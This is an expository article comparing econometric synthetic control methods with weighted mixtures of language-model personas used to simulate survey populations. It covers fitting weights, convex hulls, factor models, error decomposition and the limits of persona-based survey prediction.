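# Persona Mixtures as Synthetic Controls: When a Weighted Set of AI Personas Can Stand In for a Real Population

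## Synthetic control and persona mixtures

A persona mixture is a simulated population. To make one, researchers give a large language model descriptions of many different people and have it answer questions as each one. They then weight the answers so that the totals match survey results they already have. Synthetic control is an older method from econometrics. Economists use it to estimate what would have happened to a region if some event had not occurred, by building a comparison region from a weighted average of real ones.

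Synthetic control and persona mixtures involve the same fitting problem. Both use some data to weight a set of imperfect stand-ins so that together they match a target, and the weights then have to work outside those data. Economists have spent over twenty years learning how that last step can fail, while builders of persona mixtures came to it recently, so synthetic control is the better place to start.

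### Synthetic control

Suppose a single state passes a law and an economist wants to know its effect. The economist can see what happened in the state afterwards, but not what would have happened without the law. The usual remedy is to compare the state with a similar place that passed no such law, but often no such place exists.

Abadie and Gardeazabal (2003) faced this problem in *The Economic Costs of Conflict* when they tried to estimate what violence had cost the economy of the Basque Country, a rich industrial region of northern Spain where the separatist group ETA ran a long campaign of killings and kidnappings. A before-and-after comparison would have been misleading because all of Spain went through a downturn in the years when the violence peaked. A comparison with Spain as a whole would also have been misleading because the Basque Country was richer and more industrial. In the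 1960s, its output per head was about $5,285 a year in 1986 dollars, compared with $3,633 for Spain, and industry made up 45% of its production, compared with 27% nationally.

To build a synthetic Basque Country, Abadie and Gardeazabal took the 16 other Spanish regions and looked for the weighted average that most resembled the Basque Country before the terrorism. The best match was about 85% Catalonia and 15% Madrid, with nothing from the other 14. Its output per head in the 1960s was $5,271, and its economy moved much as the real one did until 1975. The real economy then fell behind, by around 12% at worst, and they put the loss over the 1980s and 1990s at about 10%.

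In the method's vocabulary, a comparison unit that may receive weight is a donor, and the donors together form the donor pool. Write $X_{1m}$ for the target's value on characteristic $m$ (output per head, say) and $X_{jm}$ for donor $j$'s value. The method picks the weights $w_j$ that make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_m v_m \Big( X_{1m} - \sum_j w_j X_{jm} \Big)^2 \quad \text{with } w_j \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_j w_j = 1$$

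The inner sum is the blend's value on characteristic $m$, so the bracket is how far the blend misses the target. The numbers $v_m$ set how much each miss counts. Abadie and Gardeazabal chose them so that the blend best reproduced the path of Basque output in the 1960s. Once the weights $w_j$ are fixed, the estimate of what would have happened without the event in a later year $t$ is $\sum_j w_j Y_{jt}$, where $Y_{jt}$ is donor $j$'s actual outcome that year. The estimated effect of the event is the target's actual outcome minus this estimate.

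The best-known example of synthetic control concerns Proposition 99, which California voters passed in November 1988. The law raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and funded anti-smoking campaigns. Smoking in California fell afterwards, but it had already been falling faster than in the rest of the country. By 1988, cigarette sales per person were about 27% higher elsewhere in the country, so anyone who simply compared California with the other states would have credited the law with a difference that existed before it passed.

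In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) first excluded unsuitable donors. These were four states with large tobacco programmes of their own, seven that had raised cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more, and the District of Columbia. Of the 38 states left, Utah received a weight of 0.334, Nevada 0.234, Montana 0.199, Colorado 0.164 and Connecticut 0.069. The other 33 received zero. Before the law took effect, the blend compared with the real state as follows:

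| | California | Synthetic California | Average of the 38 donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packs sold per person, 1975 | 127.1 | 127.0 | 132.8 |
| Packs sold per person, 1980 | 120.2 | 120.4 | 136.6 |
| Packs sold per person, 1988 | 90.1 | 91.6 | 114.2 |
| Retail price per pack (cents) | 89.4 | 89.4 | 87.3 |
| Beer consumed per person (gallons) | 24.3 | 24.2 | 23.8 |

The fit used sales figures from only these three years, yet the two sales curves stayed close together from 1970 to 1988. After that, sales in synthetic California kept declining gently while sales in the real state dropped sharply. The gap averaged almost 20 packs per person a year between 1989 and 2000, a fall of roughly a quarter, and had reached 26 packs by 2000. An earlier regression study had estimated the effect at about 14 packs by 1997, while Abadie and colleagues found 24. They attribute part of the difference to the choice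 of donors, because the earlier study compared California with the whole rest of the country, including states such as Massachusetts and Florida that had passed similar laws in the meantime.

The two rules on the weights confine the weighted average to the donors' convex hull. If each donor is a pin in a board, with cigarette sales measured along one edge and beer consumption along the other, a weighted average of two donors lies on the straight line between their pins. A weighted average of all the donors can lie anywhere inside a rubber band stretched around the whole set of pins, and that region is the convex hull.

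Some targets lie outside the range that a weighted average of donors can reach. New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales per person of any donor state in every year before 1988, so no average of the other states could match it. When Abadie and colleagues tried to build a synthetic New Hampshire, its mean squared error over those years was 3,437, a typical miss of nearly 60 packs per person. California's was about 3, a typical miss of under two packs. The Basque Country had a milder version of this problem. It was the most industrial region in Spain, so its synthetic control reached an industrial share of only 38%.

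Abadie and Gardeazabal keep the weights between zero and one, although allowing negative weights or weights above one would improve the fit. They explain that with enough donors whose characteristics vary independently, unrestricted weights can reproduce the target perfectly however far it lies from the donors. The economist then can't use the fit to judge whether the donors resemble the target. With the restriction, a bad fit is a visible warning, and Abadie and colleagues recommend against using the method in that case.

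A long, close match before the event can be a reason to trust the blend afterward. A state's smoking depends on hidden traits that nobody has measured, such as habits, attitudes and who has moved in, and the influence of each may change from year to year. A blend with the wrong hidden traits could match California in one year by luck, but it would struggle to match for 19 years running. Matching for that long is therefore evidence that the blend has roughly the right hidden traits, and if it does, it should continue to behave as California would have without the law. Abadie and colleagues prove a version of this for outcomes that depend linearly on the traits. They show that the possible bias shrinks as the number of years before the event grows relative to the size of the random year-to-year shocks.

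They also checked the method against cases where the true answer was known, or nearly so. In this placebo test, they pretended that each of the 38 donor states in turn had passed the law in 1988, built a synthetic version of that state and measured the spurious "effect". California's mean squared gap after the law was about 130 times the one before it, and no other state had as large a ratio. If the law had been assigned to a state at random, the chance of California having the largest ratio would have been 1 in 39, or 2.6%.

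Pickett, Hill and Cowan (2026), in *Synthetic Control Misconceptions*, count more than 5,000 uses of synthetic control by December 2025. They warn that users trust a close fit too readily and that averages of very unlike donors can mislead.

### Persona mixtures

A persona is a language model prompted to answer as a described person. For example, the prompt might describe a 67-year-old retired nurse in Ohio who goes to church and distrusts large companies, then ask a multiple-choice survey question. The same model can simulate a different respondent when given a new description. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) starts from attributes such as political ideology or cognitive biases, and uses a second model to write each selection of attributes up as a coherent profile.

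A persona whose description comes from one real person's data is a digital twin. In *SYN-DIGITS*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) made twins of 500 users of a film-rating site. They gave GPT-4.1-mini each user's ratings from one set of 250 films and had it guess that user's ratings for 250 others.

Asking a few hundred personas one question and counting their answers gives a marginal distribution, which is the share of the group choosing each option on that question alone. The answers from an unweighted set are usually too similar. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compares human and simulated answers on SocSci210, a collection of social-science outcomes. Answers from the model Socrates-DPO varied less than the human ones on 92.4% of outcomes, typically about half as much, and the model gave the same answer every time on 28 outcomes. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*,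 Smith and five colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) found that synthetic respondents made some answers look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups.

The nurse example shows one way this can happen. Suppose 60% of real people who fit the description favour some policy. If the model gives the most likely answer every time, all of a hundred such personas will favour it. Survey researchers also treat a real respondent's answer as partly a matter of chance, depending on what comes to mind at that moment, and a language model's answers may have little of this variation. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that GPT-3.5, by now an old model, gave almost the same reply each time to several nuanced questions, as if they had a correct answer. The paper adds that this does not show which part of a model's training is responsible.

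Weights can repair some of the damage. Suppose 90 of 100 personas say yes to a question and 10 say no, while a good human poll found 60% and 40%. Give the ten dissenters a weight of 0.04 each and let the other ninety share the remaining 0.6, and the mixture matches the poll. On one question this is trivial. The work lies in finding a single set of weights that does it for many questions at once. If $d_{j,ik}$ is 1 when persona $j$ chooses option $k$ on question $i$, and 0 otherwise, the mixture's predicted share for that option is

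$$\hat r_{ik} = \sum_j w_j \, d_{j,ik}$$

and the researcher picks the $w_j$ that bring these predictions closest to the human shares. The questions used for fitting, whose human answers are known, are reference questions. A target question is one whose human answers are unknown and which the mixture has to predict. They play the parts that the years before and after 1988 played in California.

Wang and colleagues require the predicted shares for each question, rather than the weights themselves, to add up to about one. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, treat each weight as the probability of drawing that persona and let the probabilities change with the topic. They also found that persona descriptions alone often left the output too repetitive, so they added examples of real people's writing to the prompts. Variety in the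 personas matters because weighting cannot produce an answer that no persona gives. If all hundred personas had said yes, no weighting could have produced a no, and the human poll would have lain outside the convex hull, like New Hampshire.

People want these mixtures because asking humans is slow and expensive. The most direct use is predicting survey results, and Wang and colleagues also mention testing policies on simulated publics before they are adopted. Fan and colleagues consider a firm with many possible product changes and no customer feedback on any of them. Companies already pay for digital twins of this kind. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that the pharmacy and insurance company CVS Health used 400,000 of them to study how to get patients to take their medicine. The vendor, Simile, puts its own accuracy at 85–99%. By contrast,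 *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Pew team's digital twins estimated the public mood poorly and did especially badly for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

Persona mixtures can also be used to build AI systems. Bui and colleagues generated reviews and news articles with their mixture and trained text classifiers on them. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which of two replies is better, and a mixture could supply such judgements on behalf of a population at very little cost.

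### Marginal and joint distributions

A mixture can match a population on each question separately and still misdescribe the population. Suppose we ask the 100 people in an invented town whether they smoke and whether they support a higher cigarette tax.

| | Smokes | Does not smoke | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the tax | 2 | 58 | 60 |
| Opposes the tax | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

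The totals at the edges are the two marginal distributions, with 20% of people smoking and 60% supporting the tax. The four numbers in the middle are the joint distribution, the share of people giving each combination of answers. A second town could have the same totals but middle numbers of 12, 48, 8 and 32, read in the same order. In that town 60% of smokers would support the tax, compared with 10% in the first.

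Neither a researcher nor a fitting procedure can distinguish the towns using only the published totals. With four personas, one for each combination, either set of numbers can serve as weights and fit both questions exactly. If the target question is whether someone would sign a petition to repeal the tax, and only the persona who smokes and opposes the tax says yes, the first set of weights predicts 18% and the second 8%, and the fit gives no reason to prefer either prediction.

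Simulated respondents have trouble reproducing how answers relate to one another. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reviews research finding that synthetic samples can match human averages and still give different regression estimates, which describe how one answer depends on another. The earlier work surveyed in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) is a little more mixed. Language models predict fairly well which pairs of attitudes go together in a population overall, but simulated publics struggle to reproduce the correlations. Neither persona prompts nor extra training on survey data recovered the correlations in the World Values Survey, a large international poll.

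Synthetic California combined data from 38 real states and could be tested against 19 years of sales figures, and there was reason to think a match that long would be hard to get by accident. Wang and colleagues point out that a persona mixture may have more personas than questions to fit them on. A language model also generates all of the personas. When can a mixture that reproduces people's existing answers be trusted to predict their answers to a new question?

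## Persona weights as a synthetic control problem

Synthetic California matched the real state's cigarette sales for 19 years, and Abadie and colleagues had a mathematical reason to expect such a match to last. Whether that reason covers persona mixtures depends on what happens to the argument when personas take the place of states. The parts correspond as follows:

| | Synthetic control | Example | Persona mixture |
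|---|---|---|---|
| What the blend stands in for | Treated unit | California | Target population |
| What goes into the blend | Donors | 38 other states | Personas |
| Data for fitting the weights | Pre-period outcomes | Sales before the law | Human answers to reference questions |
| What the blend must predict | Later outcomes without the event | Sales after 1988 if there had been no law | Human answers to target questions |
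| What the prediction uses | Donors' later outcomes | Other states' sales after 1988 | Personas' answers to target questions |
| Test with a known answer | Placebo test on a donor | Pretending another state passed the law | Predicting a question that people have already answered |

### The factor model

The argument starts from a factor model. Let $i$ number the states and $t$ the years. Abadie and colleagues assume that, without the law, sales in state $i$ would be

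$$Y_{it} = \delta_t + \lambda_t \cdot \mu_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

plus a similar term for characteristics that economists can measure. Here $\mu_i$ is a list of the state's hidden traits, and $\lambda_t$ is a list of how strongly each trait affects sales in year $t$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives the traits' total contribution. A nationwide trend, $\delta_t$, moves every state alike, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is chance. A blend with California's traits has California's expected sales in every year, however much $\lambda_t$ changes.

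Shi, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *On the Assumptions of Synthetic Control Methods*, show that this simple formula can come from averaging over individuals, even for something as complicated as smoking or opinion. Suppose 30% of a population belongs to a type that says yes to some question 80% of the time, and the other 70% to a type that says yes 40% of the time. The share of the population that says yes is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 52%. The sizes of the types are the hidden traits, and their rates of saying yes are the $\lambda$s. A new question changes the rates but not the sizes. The population's share is still a sum of products, however odd the psychology behind each type's answers.

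This only works for averages. Shi and colleagues simulated groups of people whose behaviour was nonlinear, and synthetic control predicted the groups' mean outcomes well but their medians badly. The method therefore suits survey shares, which are averages, but not a film's median star rating. Adding characteristics to the fit requires the same caution. Matching the share of people under 30 is safe, but matching the average age may not be. When Shi and colleagues added averages of individual characteristics to a simulated fit, the mean squared error fell slightly on the fitted periods, from 0.07 to 0.06, but rose on new periods, from 0.14 to 0.24.

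For a survey, let $j$ number the questions and $i$ the personas. Write $P_j$ for the share of the population that says yes to question $j$, and $q_{ij}$ for how often persona $i$ says yes when a researcher asks it the question repeatedly. There are now two factor models:

$$P_j = \lambda_j \cdot \mu + \varepsilon_j \qquad\qquad q_{ij} = \tilde\lambda_j \cdot \tilde\mu_i + \tilde\varepsilon_{ij}$$

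Fan and colleagues use one set of quantities for people and another, marked by tildes, for digital twins. A twin's traits $\tilde\mu_i$ depend on the description in the prompt and on how the language model interprets it. The list $\tilde\lambda_j$ shows how strongly each trait affects the model's answers to question $j$. Abadie and colleagues assume that a given trait affects sales equally in every state, so California and Utah have the same $\lambda_t$. But $\lambda_j$ for people and $\tilde\lambda_j$ for personas can differ.

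### Three sources of error

Write $P_*$ for the population's share on the target question and $q_{i*}$ for persona $i$'s. The mixture predicts $\sum_i w_i q_{i*}$, so its error is the difference between that and $P_*$. Now choose any numbers $c_j$, one for each reference question, and think of them as a recipe for working out the target answer from the reference answers. Subtract $\sum_j c_j P_j$ from the error and add it back, then do the same with the mixture's version, $\sum_j c_j \sum_i w_i q_{ij}$. After regrouping, the error is

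$$P_* - \sum_i w_i q_{i*} = \underbrace{\Big(P_* - \sum_j c_j P_j\Big)}_{\text{human gap}} + \underbrace{\sum_j c_j\Big(P_j - \sum_i w_i q_{ij}\Big)}_{\text{misfit}} + \underbrace{\sum_i w_i\Big(\sum_j c_j q_{ij} - q_{i*}\Big)}_{\text{persona gap}}$$

The human gap is the amount by which the population departs from the recipe. The misfit is the sum of the mixture's errors on the reference questions, each multiplied by that question's $c_j$. The persona gap is the amount by which the personas depart from the recipe, averaged using the mixture's weights. Fan and colleagues use this identity as the first step in proving limits on their method's error with finite data.

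The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any $c_j$. It becomes useful when some recipe works well for people, because then the human gap is small and any large error must come from the misfit or the personas.

Suppose 60% of a population trusts the government, 40% says religion is important, and the target question is whether the government should fund church schools. Suppose also that 50% of people support the funding, halfway between the two reference shares. The recipe is then half of each share, and the human gap is zero. A researcher finds weights that reproduce the 60% and the 40% exactly, so the misfit is also zero. But if the language model has every persona answer the church-school question just as it answered the religion question, the mixture predicts 40%. The persona gap accounts for all ten points of the error.

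The researcher who fitted those weights would have seen a perfect score, because of these errors, only the misfit shows up in fitting. Measuring the human gap requires the population's answer to the target question, which the mixture is supposed to supply. Measuring the persona gap also requires human answers. The researcher can ask the personas the target question and calculate how far they depart from a proposed recipe, but finding the recipe that holds among people requires human answers to that question.

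In synthetic control, the factor model supplies the recipe. If the years before the law between them bring out every hidden trait, some combination of their $\lambda$s equals the $\lambda_t$ of a later year. The proof by Abadie and colleagues contains the coefficients explicitly. For an earlier year $s$, with $n$ running over all the years before the law, the coefficient is

$$c_s = \lambda_t \Big(\sum_n \lambda_n^\top \lambda_n\Big)^{-1} \lambda_s^\top$$

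California and the donor states share the same $\lambda$s, so the same formula applies to all of them. The nationwide trend cancels because the weights sum to one. The gaps for California and the donors then contain only chance shocks, and the misfit, which the economist can observe, accounts for almost all of the error.

Even among states, the argument depends on a good match. *Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Pre-Treatment Fit* (2019) shows that when the match is imperfect, the weights generally fail to recover the target's hidden traits, however many earlier years there are. In *On the Misspecification of Linear Assumptions in Synthetic Control*, Nazaret, Shi and Blei (2023) study the case where no blend of donors has quite the target's mix of people. Their limit on the error also has three parts. The first depends on how far the blend differs from the target in measured characteristics,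 and the second is the worst misfit in any year before the event. The third depends on unmeasured characteristics, and nobody can calculate it. It is zero if the effect of those characteristics in the later year equals some weighted average of their effects in the earlier years, and Nazaret and colleagues argue that it is small. They too assume that people with the same characteristics behave alike wherever they live, so their limit would cover a persona mixture only if personas answered as the matching people do.

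### Perfect fits that disagree

Personas can also fail to share a recipe with one another. Here are three personas and a population, with every number a share saying yes:

| | Population | Persona A | Persona B | Persona C | Half A, half B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference question 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reference question 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reference question 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
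| Target question | unknown | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

A mixture of half persona A and half persona B matches the population on all three reference questions and predicts 0.5 on the target. Persona C alone also matches on all three, but predicts 0.7. Every mixture that gives A and B equal weights and the rest to C fits perfectly too, so a perfect fit is compatible with any prediction from 0.5 to 0.7.

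The fits disagree because no recipe works for all three personas. If one worked for A and B, its coefficients would satisfy

$$0.9c_1 + 0.1c_2 + 0.5c_3 = 0.8 \qquad\qquad 0.3c_1 + 0.7c_2 + 0.5c_3 = 0.2$$

Averaging the two equations gives $0.6c_1 + 0.4c_2 + 0.5c_3 = 0.5$. The left side is the recipe applied to C's answers, so C would have to give 0.5 on the target question, but C gives 0.7. Adding a constant to the recipe would not help, because averaging leaves the constant unchanged.

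One recipe that does work for A and B is to take the share on question 1 and subtract a fifth of the share on question 3. For the population it gives 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5. If the true answer turns out to be 0.7, the errors break down like this:

| | Human gap | Misfit | Persona gap | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C alone | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

C is right in this case because it departs from the recipe exactly as people do. If the true answer is 0.5, people follow the recipe, so the mixture of A and B is right and C is off by 0.2. A fitting program still has to return weights. One that breaks ties in favour of evenly spread weights would give each persona a third and predict about 0.57, which depends as much on the tie-breaking rule as on people's answers.

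If a single recipe held for every persona, all perfect fits would give the same prediction, $\sum_j c_j P_j$. So if perfect fits give different predictions, the personas lack a common recipe. Agreement is weaker evidence, since every perfect fit in the church-schools example predicts 40%, which is wrong.

The three personas are the purest case of the danger that Pickett and colleagues see in trusting a close fit, but the danger also appears in less tidy data. Shi and colleagues simulated a target and five donor groups over 20 periods, and gradually increased the number of types of people whose shares differed between the groups. Once there were more such types than donors, the error rose steeply on new periods, much faster than on the periods used for fitting.

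### Where personas differ from states

Economists can only use donors that exist, such as states or countries. Abadie (2021) explains in *Using Synthetic Controls* that the target then usually lies somewhat outside the donors' convex hull. In that case there is normally a single best set of weights, most of them zero. In his example, matching West Germany before its 1990 reunification on six economic characteristics gave weight to only five of 16 countries, including Austria (0.42) and the United States (0.22). When a target lies inside the hull, infinitely many sets of weights typically match it perfectly.

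A researcher can keep creating personas until some weighted mix of them matches the target. Wang and colleagues' system writes new personas up to a chosen budget and targets some of them at questions that existing personas answer too similarly. Adding personas makes a perfect fit easier to reach but less informative, since a large pool is likely to contain many combinations like A, B and C. Wang and colleagues accept that the right ensemble is not unique, observing that if personas matched to people's demographics can reproduce a population's answers, some other ensemble can too. Abadie notes that a larger donor pool raises the risk of fitting noise, especially when there are few earlier periods to match.

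The unlimited supply of personas does help with another requirement: Shi and colleagues need every type of person in the target to be present in at least one donor. If the pool lacks a type, anyone can write a persona description for it, whereas an economist can't add a missing type of person to a real donor such as Utah. The new description helps only if the model answers differently because of it.

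The difference between a persona, which is a simulated individual, and California, a state of millions, is not a problem in itself. Shi and colleagues point out that donors need not be the same kind of group as the target. They built a synthetic California from the Census Bureau's nine regional divisions, and it tracked the real one closely. They do require that, once we know everything relevant about a person, the group the person comes from makes no further difference to the outcome. A Utahn and a Californian who are alike in age, income, upbringing and so on should smoke about the same amount. The equivalent requirement for a persona mixture is that a language model given a description of a person gives each answer as often as people who fit that description do.

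This assumption becomes much harder to defend. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, play 2,058 American survey participants and rate the film *Toy Story*. About two-thirds of the simulated ratings were four stars and none were five, while a quarter of the human raters, who were users of a film site, gave it five. The two groups probably differed in taste, but it is hard to believe that not one of 2,058 real Americans would have given the film five stars.

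A bias that all the personas share is especially hard to correct. Suppose the model tends to agree, so that every persona says yes to the target question ten points more often than the people it describes. When the units are states, a shift that affects all of them is harmless because it moves California and its donors together, but this bias moves only the donors. Since the weights sum to one, every possible mixture has the same ten-point bias. Fan and colleagues add artificial respondents to their mixture, each of which always picks the same option, partly to absorb general tendencies like this. These respondents can offset a bias that runs through all the questions, but not one that appears only on the target question, because the fit provides no way to correct it.

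Survey questions, unlike years, have no order in time. This matters less for the factor model, because shuffling the years before the law would leave the best-fitting weights unchanged. But Abadie and colleagues also justify synthetic control for outcomes that develop from the previous year's outcomes, where a match in a single year can be enough. That justification doesn't apply to survey questions, because answers to one question do not develop from answers to the one before it. Researchers also can't expect one question to resemble the last, as they would ordinarily expect 1989 to resemble 1988, so they have to judge from the content of a target question whether it draws on the same attitudes as the reference questions.

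Persona weighting is simpler than ordinary synthetic control in two respects. Shi and colleagues require each group's make-up to stay the same throughout the study, at least in the characteristics that distinguish it from other groups. That is hard to meet for a state over 30 years, because people move in and out. A persona's description stays the same from one question to the next, and a population hardly changes during a single survey, although using reference answers from polls taken years apart would reintroduce the problem. The questions also don't have to be in any order, so any question with known answers can serve as the target. Fan and colleagues held out each of 489 opinion questions in turn and predicted it from the rest.

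Finally, nothing like Proposition 99 happens to the target population, so a persona mixture that predicts a survey answer doesn't need two of the assumptions economists make. They have to assume that people did not react to an event before it took place, and that the event did not affect the donors. Abadie notes that reunification may have diverted West German demand and investment from neighbours such as Austria to East Germany, which would make Austria a poor guide to how West Germany would have done without reunification.

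A persona mixture's estimate is also easier to check than a conventional synthetic control's. Nobody can observe California without Proposition 99, but researchers can ask a few hundred people from the target population a new question and measure the mixture's error to within several points. However, running that poll reduces the need for the mixture.

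## The view that a mixture need only span the population's answers

Wang and colleagues treat a persona's description as a way to make a language model answer differently, and they consider the persona useful if its answers help to rebuild the population's. A persona described as a retired nurse in Ohio can therefore be useful even if it answers nothing like a real retired nurse in Ohio. They call this "preference reconstruction, not profiling" on the web page for *Prompts to Proxies*, which they first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026.

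They call the personas a functional basis. In mathematics, a basis is a set of building blocks that can be combined in the right proportions to make everything else of their kind. A screen makes yellow from only red and green light, and opinions can combine in a similar way. Suppose half the people in a town say yes to both of two questions and the other half say no to both. Persona X says yes to question 1 and no to question 2, and persona Y does the opposite. Weighted equally, X and Y correctly predict 50% yes on each question, although nobody in the town answers like either of them.

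### The learnability condition

Wang and colleagues borrow their terms from revealed preference theory, the branch of economics that infers what people want from what they choose. A person with preferences $p$ gives answers $h(p)$, a list with one number for each option of each question. A prompt induces some preferences $\hat p$ in a language model, which then gives answers $f(\hat p)$. Write $\mathcal P$ for all the preferences that people have and $\hat{\mathcal P}$ for all those that a model can be made to express. Human preferences are learnable when

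$$h(\mathcal P) \subset \operatorname{conv}\big(f(\hat{\mathcal P})\big)$$

where conv stands for the convex hull. Every person's answers must be a weighted average of answers that the model can give. The same then holds for populations. A population's answers are an average of its members' answers, so if each member is a blend of personas, the population is a blend of those blends.

This is a weaker requirement than giving each person a matching persona, one that reproduces all their answers by itself, and much weaker than having one persona answer for everybody. How much weaker depends on what counts as a person's answers. If they are probabilities, someone who would say yes 60% of the time is easy to build from a persona that always says yes and one that always says no. But if people tick one box per question, a blend reaches exactly 100% on every box a person ticked only if every persona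 with any weight ticked the same boxes. The condition then requires a matching persona for everyone, which the view was meant to avoid.

X and Y reproduce the town's totals but fail the condition, because half the town says yes to both questions and no blend of X and Y does. The condition is stricter than the researcher needs because it covers every population the same people could form, including one made up only of those who say yes to both. To simulate one population, the researcher needs only that population's shares to lie in the hull.

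Even then, the hull guarantees only that good weights exist, and the researcher still has to find them. With personas A, B and C, a perfect fit to the reference questions could still miss the target by 20 points. Wang and colleagues say that a survey measures preferences imperfectly, since different preferences can fit the same results, and that more questions reduce this ambiguity without removing it. They give no bound on the error of their full method when the number of questions is finite. Matching the totals on each question also doesn't ensure that the correlations between answers match. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, personas' answers on unrelated issues were still 1.5 times (Qwen3.8-27B) and 2.4 times (Gemma-4-26B-A4B) as strongly correlated as people's after the researchers had matched the totals on every question.

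### Building a varied pool

The method's first stage searches for varied personas, since variety matters if resemblance doesn't. Wang and colleagues keep a bank of attributes grouped by area. Some areas are topics such as economics or politics, and others come from psychological theories, such as the Big Five personality traits. A language model also reads the survey's questions and proposes attributes that might lead people to answer them differently. For each persona, the system draws about ten attributes and has a model write them up in a sentence or two.

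The system begins with ten personas per subject area, has them answer the questions, and measures how varied the answers are. The measure is question entropy. If a share $p_{ik}$ of the personas choose option $k$ on question $i$, which has $K_i$ options, then

$$H_i = \frac{-\sum_k p_{ik}\log_2 p_{ik}}{\log_2 K_i}$$

Entropy is 0 when every persona gives the same answer and 1 when the answers divide evenly among the options. A yes-or-no question that splits the personas 90 to 10 scores 0.47.

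The system then adds personas in rounds until the pool reaches about 300. It adds more from subject areas whose personas give varied answers where the rest of the pool does not. To score an area, it divides the entropy of that area's answers to each question by the entropy of the whole pool's answers, then adds up the results. For example, if the answers from personas built around religion have an entropy of 0.6 on a question, that question adds 3 to religion's total when the pool's entropy is 0.2, but only 0.67 when the pool's entropy is 0.9.

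The system also finds the three questions with the least varied answers and has a model suggest attributes for each. If a question is repeatedly among the three, the system combines that question's attributes with those of the best-scoring subject area. On a survey about trust in science, removing all the attributes derived from the survey's own questions lowered average entropy from 0.445 to 0.395.

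None of this uses human answers. The pool depends on the survey's wording and the model's responses to it, so Wang and colleagues can keep the same personas for a different population and change only the weights. They did this when they applied a pool built for the United States to Hong Kong.

However, question entropy is calculated one question at a time, so it doesn't show how a pool's answers to different questions constrain each other. X and Y disagree on both questions, so a pool of the two scores a perfect 1 on each. But any blend of them gives "yes" shares that add up to 100% across the two questions. If 80% of a population says yes to question 1 and 70% to question 2, no weighting of X and Y comes close to matching both shares.

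Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, take a similar view but measure variety across several traits together. At Google DeepMind, they used a system called AlphaEvolve to repeatedly rewrite the code that produces personas. It kept the versions whose personas were most spread out on six measures, including the volume of their convex hull and the size of the largest gap between them. On new questionnaires, with Gemma 3 27B playing the personas, the best versions beat all four alternatives on every measure. Paglieri and colleagues argue that once a pool covers the full range of human attitudes, researchers can always re-sample it to match a particular population.

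The two groups differ over what it means to cover the range. Two personas at opposite extremes span every position between them, which is enough for Wang and colleagues. Paglieri and colleagues also want moderates in the pool, and they note that the attitudes people hold need not form a convex set. If everyone in a population is at one extreme or the other, the average of the two is a moderate position that nobody holds.

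### Fitting the weights

Human answers enter at the second stage. Wang and colleagues choose the weights $w_j$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i,k}\big(r_{ik}-\hat r_{ik}\big)^2 \;+\; \alpha\sum_j |w_j| \;+\; 100\sum_i\Big(\sum_k \hat r_{ik}-1\Big)^2$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is the share of people who chose option $k$ on question $i$, $\hat r_{ik}$ is the mixture's prediction, and $n$ is the number of options across all the questions. The sum on the left measures how far the mixture misses the human answers, and the sum on the right pushes the predicted shares for each question towards a total of one. When every persona answers every question, this is the same as pushing the weights to sum to one. The constraint is soft, and in the main tests the totals ranged from 0.911 to 1.000.

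The sum in the middle is an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights. Statisticians call a regression with this penalty a lasso, and they normally use it to set the weights of unhelpful variables to zero. Wang and colleagues choose the penalty's strength, $\alpha$, by repeatedly leaving out some of the known questions and checking which value gives the best predictions for them.

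The formula allows negative weights. If the weights sum to one and the negative ones total −0.3, the positive ones total 1.3 and the penalty is $1.6\alpha$. With no negative weights, the penalty is $\alpha$ whether the mixture contains ten personas or two hundred. The penalty therefore mainly discourages negative weights, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

Classical synthetic control forbids negative weights. A mixture with negative weights can leave the convex hull, so the researcher loses the warning that a bad fit gave in New Hampshire's case. The mixture can also predict impossible shares. If two personas have weights of 1.2 and −0.2 and only the second says yes, the predicted share is −20%. Wang and colleagues set such predictions to zero and rescale the rest before calculating some of their accuracy measures, though not the squared error. The mixture may still predict totals well,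 but a negative weight can't be a share of the population, so a researcher can't draw simulated people from the mixture in proportion to their weights.

*Synthetic control method with convex hull restrictions* (2020) shows that, under certain conditions, the classical restriction sets many weights to zero without a further penalty. A researcher could therefore keep the mixture small without giving up the warning.

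Economists have still relaxed the rule. Doudchenko and Imbens (2016), in *Balancing, Regression, Difference-In-Differences and Synthetic Control Methods*, allow negative weights, do not require weights to sum to one, and use penalties such as the lasso's to limit overfitting. They note that the classical restrictions let economists find weights when there are few earlier outcomes for each donor. Persona mixtures are often in that position. The shortest survey that Wang and colleagues tested has 67 questions, which leaves about 57 to fit 300 weights.

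A negative weight does not prove that the target lies outside the hull, because, as *The Synthetic Control Method with Nonlinear Outcomes* (2023) points out, negative weights can often match a target inside it too. If 50% of a population says yes and three personas say yes 10%, 60% and 70% of the time, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on the 10% and 60% personas give 50%. Weights of 2 and −1 on the 60% and 70% personas also give 50%, and both of those personas are closer to the population than the 10% persona is.

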